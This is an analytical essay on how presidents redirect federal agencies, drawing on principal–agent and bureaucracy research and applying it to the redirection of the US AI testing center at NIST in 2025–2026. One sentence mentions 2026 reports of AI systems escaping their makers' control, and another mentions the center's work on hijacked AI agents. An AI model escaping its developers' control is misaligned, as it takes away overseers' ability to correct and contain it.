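In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), Terry Moe asked where legal protections for agencies come from. He started with interest groups, because they have the strongest reasons to care how an agency is built. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, another set of student notes, he argued that a group wants an agency with reasonable autonomy, staffed by professionals, whose behaviour it can predict. The group knows that its opponents may one day be in power, so it will accept rules that constrain its allies if they also constrain its opponents. The opponents usually have enough votes to demand concessions, and they ask for features that will make the agency easier to obstruct. Moe concluded that nobody designs American agencies to be effective.

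Some evidence supports the link between uncertainty about future elections and insulation. Gersen cites a study by Volden, who found that state legislators used insulated boards more when they faced greater political uncertainty. In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and David Lewis examined 425 federal agencies established between 1946 and 1995. Agencies created by presidents and their officials through executive action were significantly less insulated from presidential control than agencies Congress created by statute. Presidents also created more agencies on their own when Congress found it harder to legislate. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), Lewis found that Congress insulated new agencies more when it had more reason to distrust the sitting president.

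The US center fits this pattern closely. The Commerce Department set it up two days after Biden signed his order, with no board, no fixed terms for its leaders and no income of its own. The executive branch could create the center that fast because it didn't need Congress, and Trump's officials could change it without Congress for the same reason.

Howell and Lewis's comparison doesn't prove that a statute would have preserved the old mission. Presidents may choose executive action for the agencies they most want to control, in which case the legal form partly reflects their wish for control. Insulation also sometimes fails, as in 2025, when new leaders redirected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau even though it had both a statute and its own source of funding.

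Insulation also has a democratic drawback. Shepsle (1999), in *The political economy of state reform*, accepted that elections make politicians think about the short term, but argued that shielding policy from elections undermines the legitimacy that representative government needs. A voter who supported Trump in 2024 could reasonably ask why an executive branch office should keep pursuing his predecessor's aims. Supporters of stronger protection for the institute usually answer that the measurement of dangerous abilities should not depend on who is in power.

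### Which principal is in charge

The basic theory has one principal, but a federal agency answers to several. Their disagreements give the agency some freedom to set policy, because no law can replace a policy if any of the three players who must consent prefers it to the alternative. In the model above, legislation could not overturn any policy between 0.4 and 0.7 under the old president. Under the new president, the range is wider, from 0.2 to 0.6.

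Political scientists have argued most about control of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law. In the 1970s the FTC took on whole industries, and in 1978 it proposed to restrict television advertising aimed at children. Congress responded with hostile hearings and new limits on the agency's powers, and in 1980 a lapse in funding closed it for a day. Many observers concluded that the FTC had been acting outside Congress's control until Congress finally intervened.

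In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Weingast and Mark Moran disagreed, arguing that senators on the subcommittee overseeing the FTC had encouraged its activism and that most of them had left by 1979. On this reading, the FTC had faithfully followed its old principals, and the new ones, who disliked what it was doing, punished it. Weingast and Moran also found that the kinds of cases the FTC brought changed with the voting records of the subcommittee's members. Gersen credits their work with helping to start a school of research on "congressional dominance".

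Moe replied in 1987 that Weingast and Moran had left out the president and the agency's own leaders. Richard Nixon had appointed reforming chairmen from 1970 onward, and in 1977 Jimmy Carter chose Michael Pertschuk, a strong advocate for consumers. The FTC might have become more active because of the people who ran it, whatever the subcommittee wanted. Moe also thought that Weingast and Moran had said too little about how a subcommittee makes an agency obey. Pertschuk's career shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations, since he had been a senior aide on the Senate committee that oversaw the FTC.

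The dispute is hard to settle because a legislature would never punish an agency it controlled completely or one it ignored, so a quiet Congress is consistent with both sides. The US center is similarly hard to interpret because the presidency and the Senate changed hands within weeks of each other, and the center's mandate therefore matches the party in control of the Senate perfectly. The documents point to the President and the Secretary, however, which favours Moe's emphasis on the executive in this case. The two explanations may also apply at different times, because a Congress that had little influence over the redirection could still decide whether the center survives.

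### Staff who care about the work

In the basic theory, agents would prefer to avoid work, but many public employees chose their jobs because they care about the result. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles Police Department as its example, argues that officials are especially difficult to monitor, and that agencies tend to make up for this by hiring people whose own biases motivate them. It also describes how outside monitoring makes officials too worried about being investigated.

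Strong opinions can also make an agent more useful. Gersen describes a model by Bendor and Meirowitz in which officials choose whether to acquire expertise. Those who disagree with the politicians are more willing to make the effort to learn, so politicians sometimes do better to delegate to them. This qualifies the ally principle, and it may apply to AI testing. People who spend years learning how to check whether a model could help build a biological weapon are probably more worried than average about that.

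In the one-line model, the new president orders the agency to move to 0.2, and it does. If staff care about their old mission, he may get less, because some will put less effort into the new tasks and others will leave. His orders can change what the center works on within a day, but the quality of its reports on Chinese models depends on whether he can find evaluators who want to write them.

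## How presidents redirect agencies: appointments, budgets and reporting lines

Principal–agent theory explains why a new president distrusts the agencies he inherits, but it is less useful for predicting which tools he will use on them. Three American writers, two of whom had worked for a president, did the most to answer that question.

### Politicization and centralization

Richard Nathan, an official in Richard Nixon's administration, drew on that experience in *The Administrative Presidency* (1983). Nixon began by sending Congress large bills, including welfare reform, and Congress blocked or rewrote many of them. For his second term he planned to rely on powers he already had. He asked his appointees to resign, and he intended to put trusted aides into the departments and change policy through regulations, spending decisions and reorganization. Watergate ended the attempt. Nathan thought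 Ronald Reagan later used the same method more successfully, largely because Reagan's staff checked that appointees agreed with the president before they took office. Nathan defended the method, within legal limits, because he thought elected leaders should manage what the government does.

Moe turned this history into a general theory in *The Politicized Presidency* (1985). Voters hold a president responsible for far more than he controls, and he has four or eight years to satisfy them. He can't remake Congress or the civil service in that time, but he can choose appointees and enlarge his own staff. He will therefore use appointments to politicize agencies and move decisions into the White House to centralize control. Moe expected every president to do this, whatever his party or character. Some scholars urged presidents to rely on neutral competence, meaning expert work done to the same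 standard for any leader. Moe thought this advice asked presidents to act against their own interests, because they want responsive competence, which is expert work directed to their aims.

Elena Kagan, who worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later joined the Supreme Court, described in *Presidential Administration* (2001) how Clinton sent agency heads formal directives after Republicans won Congress in 1994, then announced the results as his own. She counted 107 directives in his eight years, compared with nine from Reagan and four from George H. W. Bush. She argued that presidential control makes agencies more energetic and more accountable, because voters can see what a president does much more easily than what an agency does.

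### How well the premises hold

Voters reward and punish presidents for the state of the economy, which is among the better-supported findings in election research. But few voters could name most federal agencies, so Moe's premise applies unevenly. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, much of the public blamed George W. Bush for the failures of the federal disaster agency, which few people had thought about a month earlier. This suggests that a president has more reason to take control of an agency once its subject begins to worry the public. Trump largely left the US center to his Commerce Secretary in 2025, but the White House became much more involved in 2026, as reports accumulated of AI systems escaping their makers' control.

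Moe also assumes that agencies left alone will not give a president what he wants. Joel Aberbach and Bert Rockman interviewed senior officials in 1970 and found few Republicans among the career staff, and considerable hostility to Nixon's plans in the social service agencies. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), by Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, matched federal personnel records with voter registrations and found that career staff did not leave in greater numbers when the other party won the presidency. But when a change of president put contracting officers at odds with their political leaders, cost overruns on the contracts they managed rose by about 8% of the average overrun, which the researchers attributed to lower morale. A president is therefore right to expect slightly worse work from staff who disagree with him, but the effect is much too small to amount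 to sabotage, and if he replaced those staff he would lose their experience.

The evidence for a steady trend toward centralization is weaker. In *Managing the President's Program* (2002), Andrew Rudalevige studied where presidents since Harry Truman had drafted their legislative proposals. Presidents used White House staff for some subjects and departments for others, and the use of White House staff did not simply rise over time. Proposals drafted in the White House did worse in Congress, and presidents seem to take this into account.

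Kagan's argument about accountability depends on the president acting in public, for example by signing a directive, because voters cannot tell whom to blame when a White House aide gives the instruction by telephone.

### Appointment and removal

An American president appoints about 4,000 people. More than 1,000 of them need Senate confirmation, which often takes months, but the president can install the rest almost at once. The president can also dismiss most appointees immediately. The main exceptions are the heads of some independent agencies, whose protection from removal the courts have been reconsidering. The director of the US center has never had that protection.

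To remove career staff, the government normally has to show poor performance or misconduct, follow a set procedure and allow an appeal. The Trump administration has tried to avoid these steps by dismissing some career employees under Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power, and claiming that this power overrides civil service law. The firings take effect immediately, while legal challenges take much longer. In June 2026, a federal appeals court agreed to have all its judges consider the question, instead of the usual panel of three (Wagner, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, 2026). In October, District Judge Jesse Furman ruled against the administration, writing that its theory would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*,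 2026). In December, another judge let a dismissed immigration judge pursue a similar case (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026).

### Vacancies and acting heads

A president can also leave a post empty or fill it temporarily. For posts that need Senate consent, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 limits who may serve as acting head and for how long, generally 210 days, with more time at the start of a new administration and while the Senate considers a nominee. Christina Kinane, in *Control without Confirmation* (2021), found that presidents sometimes prefer empty posts or acting officials to confirmed appointees because this suits their policy aims. An empty post is especially useful to a president who wants an agency to do less.

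The act does not cover the position of director at the US center, because the Senate does not confirm it. The Commerce Department can therefore keep an acting director there indefinitely.

### Budgets and withheld funds

Budgets are a slow way to redirect an agency because a president who takes office in January inherits spending plans that run until the end of September, and Congress decides what follows. Nixon tried to get around this by refusing to spend money that Congress had approved. Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which lets a president ask legislators to cancel spending but requires him to release the money if they don't agree within 45 days of continuous session.

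The Impoundment Control Act lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel it, but money withheld near the end of the financial year can expire before the 45 days are over. In August 2025 Trump used this gap to hold back about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, and in September the Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion of it frozen while a lawsuit continued.

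Agency leaders can also move money between projects without changing the total. The Indian Health Service did this when it decided to end a programme for disabled children and spend the money on other health work. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held unanimously that courts generally can't review how an agency divides a lump sum. To protect a task from losing its money this way, Congress has to name the task in the law that provides the money.

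A president can also use a lapse in funding to redirect agencies. During the 43-day government shutdown of 2025, the administration told agencies to lay off people whose programmes did not fit Trump's agenda, and about 4,200 employees at seven agencies, including the Commerce Department, received notices. A judge blocked the layoffs. According to Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*, the unions then won a settlement in September 2026 that requires agencies to drop the blanket permission for shutdown layoffs from their plans and give the unions 30 days' notice before restoring it.

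### Reorganization

From 1939, Congress repeatedly let presidents reorganize agencies by submitting plans that took effect unless legislators objected. That authority lapsed in 1984. A president now needs a new law to merge or abolish agencies that Congress created, though a department can take just a few weeks to rearrange offices it set up itself.

Spending laws can also stop a reorganization that has already begun. In October 2026 a federal court in California ordered the Department of Agriculture to stop spending on a plan to close offices and move staff around the country. Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks 'Blatantly Illegal' Trump Effort to Restructure USDA* reports the unions' argument that Congress had forbidden the department to do this without permission. The order may not last, because the spending law it relied on was due to expire about two months later. By then some of the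 staff the department wanted to move may have left.

### Reporting lines

A president can change who reviews an agency's work with a single memo. In 1981 Reagan ordered agencies to send their major draft rules to the White House budget office for review before publishing them, and every president since has kept some version of that requirement. Legal scholars disagree about whether the president can also direct a decision that Congress has given to a named official. Kagan argued that courts should usually read such laws as allowing this, unless Congress put the decision in an independent agency. Her critics reply that the president may dismiss an official who refuses but may not make the decision himself. The difference matters because dismissing an official is public and can lose the president support.

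The US center has no statute and makes no binding decisions, so this argument barely applies to it. Anyone the Commerce Secretary gives access to can supervise its work.

### Reclassifying career posts

The newest way for presidents to redirect agencies is to move career employees into a category with fewer job protections. Trump created such a category, Schedule F, in October 2020, and Joe Biden cancelled it soon after taking office. Its successor, Schedule Policy/Career, took effect on 9 March 2026 under a rule from the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service. Agencies must still fill the policy-influencing posts it covers on a nonpartisan basis, but they can dismiss the people in them at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*, the rule also cancelled a 2024 regulation that had guaranteed an appeal to employees whose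 agencies reclassified them against their wishes.

On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order that put about 8,000 posts into the schedule, nearly all at the highest ordinary civil service grade. WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026) reports that the order tripled the number of federal employees whom the government can dismiss without giving a reason. The Office of Personnel Management had first estimated about 50,000 posts, and the administration has not ruled out adding more. Agencies had one week to reclassify their staff, according to Wagner's *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (2026). That is fast for a change to jobs that laws have protected since the late 19th century, though the rule took more than a year to prepare.

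The administration's argument closely resembles Moe's. Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, said that voters elect the president and that people in senior posts must be willing to carry out his directives. Critics expect staff to stop reporting waste and abuse if they can lose their jobs for it. Kupor said the order leaves whistleblower protections in place and involves no loyalty tests. Two advocacy groups, Democracy Forward and Protect Democracy, were challenging the schedule in separate federal courts when Trump signed the order, according to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order*.

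The order lists several AI posts, but it is aimed at managers and probably reaches few of the people who run tests at the US center. A change in hiring could have affected them more. The administration had added a question to more than 70,000 job postings, asking applicants how they would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the question in September 2026, as Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications* reports, but did not stop agencies from using answers already given.

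### Comparing the levers

B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman compared several of these levers in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991). They studied seven agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years:

- the Interstate Commerce Commission
- the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission
- the FTC
- the Food and Drug Administration
- the Nuclear Regulatory Commission
- the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration
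- the Office of Surface Mining

Each agency Wood and Waterman studied regulated someone and kept regular records of its work, such as inspections or lawsuits. They turned these records into a series of counts for each agency. They then had to separate the ordinary rise and fall in an agency's output from the effect of a political event, such as a new head, a budget change or a congressional hearing. Finally, they tested whether output moved to a new level after the event.

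All seven agencies Wood and Waterman studied responded to political control. In five of them, output shifted immediately after a change of leadership. Budgets, new laws, signals from Congress and reorganizations had less effect, so they ranked appointments first. A likely reason is that staff still decide how to spend a reduced budget, while a new head decides which cases go forward and who works on them. The result supports Moe's side of the argument over the FTC, though the Senate has to approve the heads of these agencies, so Congress shares this power.

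The design makes it hard to separate the effects of a new agency head, budget and structure, because a new president often changes all three within the same year. Counts of inspections also don't show whether inspectors became less thorough. In an earlier study of the Environmental Protection Agency's clean air enforcement, Wood (1988) found that elected leaders have limited influence over an agency with ample resources and staff who are eager to use them.

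According to David Lewis's *The Politics of Presidential Appointments* (2008), presidents add more appointees to agencies whose views differ from their own, and fewer where the work is so technical that inexperienced managers would do visible damage. People owed a job for helping in the campaign tend to go where they can do little harm. Lewis also compared the scores George W. Bush's budget office gave hundreds of federal programmes, and found that programmes run by appointees scored lower on average than those run by career managers. A president who politicizes an agency therefore gains control of it, but the agency works somewhat less well.

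Lewis's two main considerations conflict for the US center. Trump inherited it from an opponent, which is a reason to send appointees, but an inexperienced director could easily spoil its tests.

### The levers at the US center

Lutnick redirected the center in June 2025, about four months after its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left. The center had no new permanent director, and its budget had not changed. This still fits Wood and Waterman's ranking because Lutnick is himself an appointee, and his arrival was the relevant change of leadership.

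The budget has changed the center's priorities less visibly. It has stayed at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's according to ABC News, while the center has taken on more work, including the reports on Chinese models and the work on adoption. Unless other parts of NIST or the companies make up the difference, each new task takes time from an old one. A president can therefore change an agency's priorities by adding tasks and keeping its funding flat, without asking Congress for a cut.

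Appointments became important in 2026. That April the administration removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, within days of hiring him, and replaced him with Chris Fall. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), Fall had held senior research posts for the Navy, run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE. Just before taking the job he was advising the deputy secretary of commerce. He had the technical background that Lewis would expect for such an agency, and he had already worked for Trump.

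Fall resigned in July after three months. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that Fall was the second director to leave in that time. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment as temporary from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. By 8 November it had not done so. Wood and Waterman's findings are a poor guide to this period, since a director who stays for three months has little time to change what an office produces. Raman also has the rest of NIST to run, so other people may direct the center.

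Two White House officials already had some of that authority. According to an account on CNA of The Information's reporting, a senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the center jointly with him. The invitation came around April 2026, near the time of Fall's appointment and the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations. In explaining the plan to move three of the center's leaders to the White House, a White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed why the leaders should be closer. These accounts all come from unnamed officials, and neither the White House nor the department had commented when Reuters relayed them.

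Earlier that month Trump had announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Kupor as its other leaders. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and none of the four works at the Commerce Department. Moe's theory would predict this move toward the White House, but the move has not given the center a single supervisor. The center's staff may now have to satisfy Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross, and perhaps Clayton too.

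The arrangement was still loose in November. The former officials who told the Associated Press about the informal reporting to a White House office described conversations that were still going on. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. Kagan's defence of presidential control is hard to apply here, because voters can't hold a president accountable for instructions they know about only from anonymous officials.

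### Independence or influence

Critics of the White House link fear that officials will soften or withhold findings, even on subjects as serious as biological weapons, to please AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in this field. The concern is reasonable even if nobody in the White House ever edits a report, because staff who expect a presidential adviser to read a finding first may choose milder words, and nobody outside would know.

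The link could also have practical benefits. Trump's June 2026 order on testing new models did not mention the center. A direct line to Kratsios and Cairncross might have won it a named role, and its supporters hope that being closer to the president will also bring more money.

The evidence doesn't yet settle the argument. The center had stopped publishing reports on particular AI systems by August 2026, after Lutnick had reportedly invited the White House officials in but before the plan to move its leaders became public. This timing is consistent with White House pressure but doesn't prove it, since a change of director or a staff shortage could also explain why the reports stopped. The promised influence is equally uncertain, because a White House office can ask for more money but only Congress can provide it.

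## Agency age and organizational culture as resistance

Appointments, budgets and reporting lines determine who gives an agency its orders, but how far its work changes depends partly on the staff, who already have an idea of what their job is. Some scholars expect long-established agencies to be better than young ones at keeping their existing work going under new leaders. If they are right, the US center's youth may help explain why Lutnick could redirect it within months of taking office.

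### Culture and the critical task

The best-known account of culture in government agencies is *Bureaucracy* (1989), by the political scientist James Q. Wilson. He defined an organization's culture as a lasting, patterned way of thinking about its main tasks and about how its members should treat one another. Much of this culture concerns the "critical task", the work that staff must do well for the organization to cope with its most pressing problem. For example, Wilson thought patrol officers learn on the street that their critical task is to take control of tense situations, regardless of what they read in the manual about enforcing the law. He said an agency has a "sense of mission" when most of its staff share a view of the critical task and are proud of it.

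An agency's culture can slow a new leader down in several ways. Recruitment can favor the old mission, since an agency that advertises for pollution lawyers attracts people who want to sue polluters. Under professional norms, a toxicologist who softens a result to please a minister risks her standing with other toxicologists, whose opinion will matter to her long after the minister has gone. Checklists, software and inspection schedules reflect the old priorities until someone rewrites them. The shared view of the agency's critical task also affects which jobs ambitious people want. Wilson's example was the State Department, where diplomats saw their work as dealing with foreign governments and gave embassy security too little attention.

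An agency's culture can weaken a new leader's control even when no one disobeys. If the leader adds a task that doesn't fit the culture, the staff will do it, but with less talent and energy than they give to the work they value.

Culture also limits resistance. Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats?*, interviewed senior career staff at four agencies about their responses to Ronald Reagan's appointees. Most of the lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division were liberals who disagreed with the new policies. They argued with their appointed superiors, as lawyers do, and in one case won federal prisoners a right to soap. But once the appointees had decided, the lawyers tried to win the cases they had to bring, and they thought leaking and sabotage were improper. Interviews may understate resistance because officials have reasons to describe themselves as loyal, but at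 least one of these lawyers lost a promotion for preparing a case according to his own beliefs.

### Newness and aging

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe coined the phrase "liability of newness" for the higher risk of failure that new organizations face. Their staff have to learn unfamiliar jobs, work out by trial and error who does what, and trust new colleagues. They also lack established relationships with the people they depend on. Stinchcombe was writing about organizations in general, but his points apply well to a government office that tests AI models. In its first year, such an office has to write its own test procedures and persuade companies to give it access to their most valuable products.

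The economist Anthony Downs applied similar reasoning to government in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). In his account, enthusiasts start a new bureau, which must quickly find outside supporters or risk closure. If it survives, its staff gain experience and add rules. Over time the enthusiasts lose influence to officials Downs called conservers, who mainly want to keep the jobs and powers they have.

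Downs concluded that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". He also thought that officials in older bureaus become more willing to change their original goals to keep the organization going. On this view, age protects an agency's existence more than its mission. An old agency might survive a hostile president because its managers change its mission to suit him.

### Four things that come with age

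An agency's ability to resist redirection depends less on its age than on the settled routines, tenured staff, legal footing and outside allies it tends to acquire as it ages. Routines slow any change of direction, but a reorganization can break them up. Tenure makes staff hard to dismiss, though managers can still move them to other work. A statute limits what a president can change by order, and allies make a change politically harder.

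These protections also develop at different speeds. A federal employee usually completes probation in one or two years. Congress can give an agency a statute on the day it opens, and a strong social movement may provide allies even earlier. A new agency that takes over existing offices inherits their routines. A young agency can therefore have all four protections, and an old one can lose most of them if its experienced staff retire and its allies turn to other causes.

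### How long agencies last

Herbert Kaufman made the first serious attempt to count agency deaths in *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976), comparing the agencies inside the executive departments in 1923 with those there in 1973. Of the roughly 175 agencies on his 1923 list, 27 had disappeared, or about 15%. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that this method overstates how durable agencies are because it misses any agency created and closed between the two dates.

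Lewis instead used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59%, although his article gives 62%. He then estimated each agency's hazard rate, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The rate was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one who was in office when the agency was created. The rate was also about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency, and about half as high for agencies created by statute as for those created by executive action.

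Part of the gap between Kaufman and Lewis comes from how they defined the end of an agency. Kaufman counted an organization as ended only when its boundaries disappeared. Lewis also counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even if many of its staff stayed. The US center has had two new names and several new tasks, but it has stayed inside NIST, so it has survived under both definitions.

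Neither study tested whether an agency's risk of being closed falls with age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) set out to do so in *Political Learning from Rare Events*. They started from the idea that politicians learn about an agency mainly when something goes wrong, which happens rarely. Because closing an agency is costly and nearly impossible to undo, politicians wait until they have seen enough failures to be confident. This predicts that the risk starts low, peaks after some years, and then declines because the agencies that are left have mostly proved themselves. Downs's theory predicts that the risk falls from the start. Theories of insulation suggest that it should rise with age, since an agency's founding coalition is strongest when the agency is created.

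Carpenter and Lewis used Lewis's data but excluded agencies that were meant to be temporary, leaving 398, of which 227 had ended. Their results best fit a risk of ending that rises and then falls, but the timing of the peak is less clear. A simple graph puts it at about five years, while some of their models put it as late as twelve. In their year-by-year estimates, the odds of ending were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first, but the difference is only marginally significant. There is stronger evidence that risk is lower in many of the years after the fifth. Downs was therefore probably wrong about an agency's first few years and closer to right about the later ones.

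Lutnick renamed the US center when it was 19 months old, an age at which the risk of termination is still rising in Carpenter and Lewis's estimates. The center also faced an unfriendly president and a government under one party's control, and it had no statute. But only about 4% of the agencies in Lewis's data ended in an average year. A rough calculation from his estimates puts the center's risk in 2025 at three to five times that, or at most about one in five, which makes its survival less surprising. The calculation is only a guide because Lewis left out offices too small for the manual, which are probably easier to close.

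Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies are less likely to be closed when the federal deficit is large, apparently because closing an agency costs money before it saves any. The deficit probably didn't protect the center much, since closing an office with a dozen staff costs almost nothing.

All three studies count closures, so an agency that keeps its name and building while its leaders replace its mission counts as a survivor. Evidence about resistance to redirection therefore has to come from individual cases.

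### The Environmental Protection Agency at ten and at 54

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was ten years old when Reagan took office in 1981. Richard Nixon had created it by reorganization plan in 1970, drawing about 6,000 staff from several departments. William Ruckelshaus, its first administrator, wanted a reputation for toughness and sued steel companies and large cities over water pollution. By 1981 the agency had about 10,000 employees and at least a dozen statutes to enforce.

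Reagan chose Anne Gorsuch, a Colorado legislator who had opposed the Clean Air Act, to run the EPA. She broke up its enforcement office and supported deep cuts to its budget. Although the agency is known for resisting political control, civil cases referred from its regional offices to headquarters fell by 79%, according to *The EPA Under Siege* (2023), a history by EDGI, a network of researchers who monitor federal environmental policy.

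Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, looked at clean air work alone, using monthly records from 1977 to 1985. The months matter because several political events happened within a short time. Wikisum's *Wood*, a set of unsigned student notes on the article, describes the order of events:

- Monitoring and enforcement jumped when Reagan was inaugurated, before his appointees could do much, and stayed high for several months.
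- Activity fell after the 1982 budget year began in October 1981, with large cuts that Congress had approved.
- Gorsuch resigned in March 1983 during congressional investigations, and activity returned to its 1980 level and kept rising.

In Wood's annual totals, the EPA appeared to follow Reagan's wishes closely, but the monthly figures suggest that staff worked against him until funding ran short. Wood concluded that a well-funded and committed agency can even move in the opposite direction from its elected leaders.

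A simpler explanation for some of the early activity may be that the EPA was finishing work it had begun under Jimmy Carter, since enforcement takes months to prepare and Gorsuch did not take over until May 1981. The sudden jump at the inauguration is harder to explain this way.

Golden found in her interviews that the EPA's senior career staff mostly accepted Gorsuch's authority, even though Gorsuch's team treated them as enemies. The strong resistance came from a few people at lower levels. Golden attributes the difference to the agency's promotion patterns, which had put moderate consensus-builders at the top and left some of the most committed staff below. The EPA therefore had more than one culture, and its managers and inspectors could respond differently to the same orders.

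Both accounts can be right, because Wood counted work that happened largely in the field. The EPA's size and geographic spread probably helped it resist as much as its age did. A new administrator can replace deputies within weeks but cannot personally supervise inspectors across the country. Allies also helped. EDGI attributes the end of the Gorsuch period to congressional subpoenas, reporters, leaks, a "Save EPA" group that included former staff, and public disapproval. By late 1983, Gorsuch and 21 other appointees had resigned.

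The EPA's record in Trump's second term is evidence against the idea that agencies become more resistant with age. The agency was 54 when he returned to office, with more routines, more tenured staff and a larger body of law behind it than in 1981. Yet the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a watchdog group, argues that the government has "all but abandoned" complex cases against serious polluters. The group counted 16 lawsuits in the first year of Trump's second term, 76% fewer than in Joe Biden's first year and 81% fewer than in Trump's first year in 2017 (NPR, 2026).

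EDGI's *Making America Polluted Again* (2026) counts only eight civil court cases. It found that the EPA opened more administrative cases, which it can bring without going to court, than under Biden, but the average fine in those cases was 29% lower and a larger share settled without any fine. The EPA told NPR that it remained committed to its core mission. Both groups are critics of the administration, but their figures show the same trend in lawsuits.

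Part of the fall came from outside the agency. The EPA depends on the Justice Department to file its lawsuits, however strong its own culture is, and at least a third of the lawyers in the department's environment division left within a year. The comparison also can't separate the effect of age from the effect of each administration's methods, because the second Trump administration was much more willing than Reagan's to remove career staff. Still, being 44 years older did not protect the EPA's enforcement work.

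### Borrowed cultures

NASA had a strong culture almost from the start. When Congress created it in 1958, the agency absorbed an aeronautics research body dating from 1915, with about 8,000 staff and several laboratories. An army rocket team led by Wernher von Braun joined two years later. Howard McCurdy's *Inside NASA* (1993) describes engineers who insisted on testing things exhaustively and on doing enough of the work themselves to judge their contractors. McCurdy found that this culture weakened as the agency aged and took on more administrative rules.

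NASA had long-established habits even when it was a new agency, but it is a weak test of whether culture helps an agency resist political leaders. John F. Kennedy wanted a Moon landing and funded it generously, so NASA's engineers rarely had to defend their critical task against him.

NIST is much older. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and its staff have resisted political interference before. In 1953 the Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin, after the bureau's tests found that a commercial battery additive did not work. Scientists across the country protested, hundreds of the bureau's staff threatened to resign, and Weeks let Astin keep his job.

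Lutnick's redirection of the US center in 2025 met no comparable protest, probably in part because he asked the center to measure different things and did not publicly ask anyone to change a result. NIST's staff share a belief in careful, impartial measurement, and they can measure a Chinese model as impartially as an American one. That belief gives them strong grounds to object to a falsified test but few to object to a new list of things to test.

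NIST's own staff also had mixed feelings about the institute. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some objected to plans to hire a prominent AI safety researcher from outside because they feared his views would damage the institute's objectivity. An old organization is less likely to defend a new unit that some of its staff see as foreign.

### The US center and the dismissals of 2025

When Trump returned to office, the institute had some outside support but none of the other three protections that usually come with age. The table compares it with the EPA.

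| | EPA, January 1981 | US center, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled routines | Ten years of lawsuits, working groups and review committees | About a year of published work |
| Tenured staff | About 10,000 employees, many with years of service | Around a dozen in late 2024, many of them new |
| Legal footing | At least a dozen statutes to enforce | None of its own |
| Outside allies | Environmental groups and members of several congressional committees | Some AI companies and a few legislators |

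Biden's 2023 order on AI told agencies to use faster hiring methods for AI specialists. The institute filled many of its posts in 2024, so a large share of its staff were probably still on probation in early 2025. Probation lasts one year for most new federal employees and two for some. During that time an agency can dismiss them with little explanation and they have few rights of appeal, so recent hires were the easiest target when the Trump administration began cutting the civil service.

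On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs at any moment and described the institute as "gutted". *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relayed that NIST staff expected to lose 497 jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees could lose their jobs and concluded that the institute was "effectively done for".

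On 3 March, NIST dismissed only 73 probationary employees (Axios, 2025), about 2% of its staff and 15% of the number people had feared. Of those, 42 worked in the offices that handle the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories. None of the 73 were technical staff. Axios gave no figure for the AI institute, but the institute's model testers are technical staff, so they presumably kept their jobs.

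Later in March, a federal judge in Maryland ordered several departments, including Commerce, to reinstate probationary workers. An appeals court suspended that order in April, and the Commerce Department then dismissed many of the workers again.

Accounts that say the administration gutted the institute in February 2025 report predicted dismissals as if they had happened. The threat of dismissal may still have led employees to accept other offers and good applicants to withdraw, and a count of dismissals would not include these losses.

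The dismissals therefore don't explain the redirection. Lutnick kept most of the people who could test models and gave them a new list of tasks, which fits with the center continuing its work on hijacked AI agents. The staff probably saw their critical task as finding out what an AI model can do, and Lutnick's mandate still included that. Wilson's account would predict more trouble with the tasks furthest from that work, such as opposing foreign regulation and helping American companies find customers.

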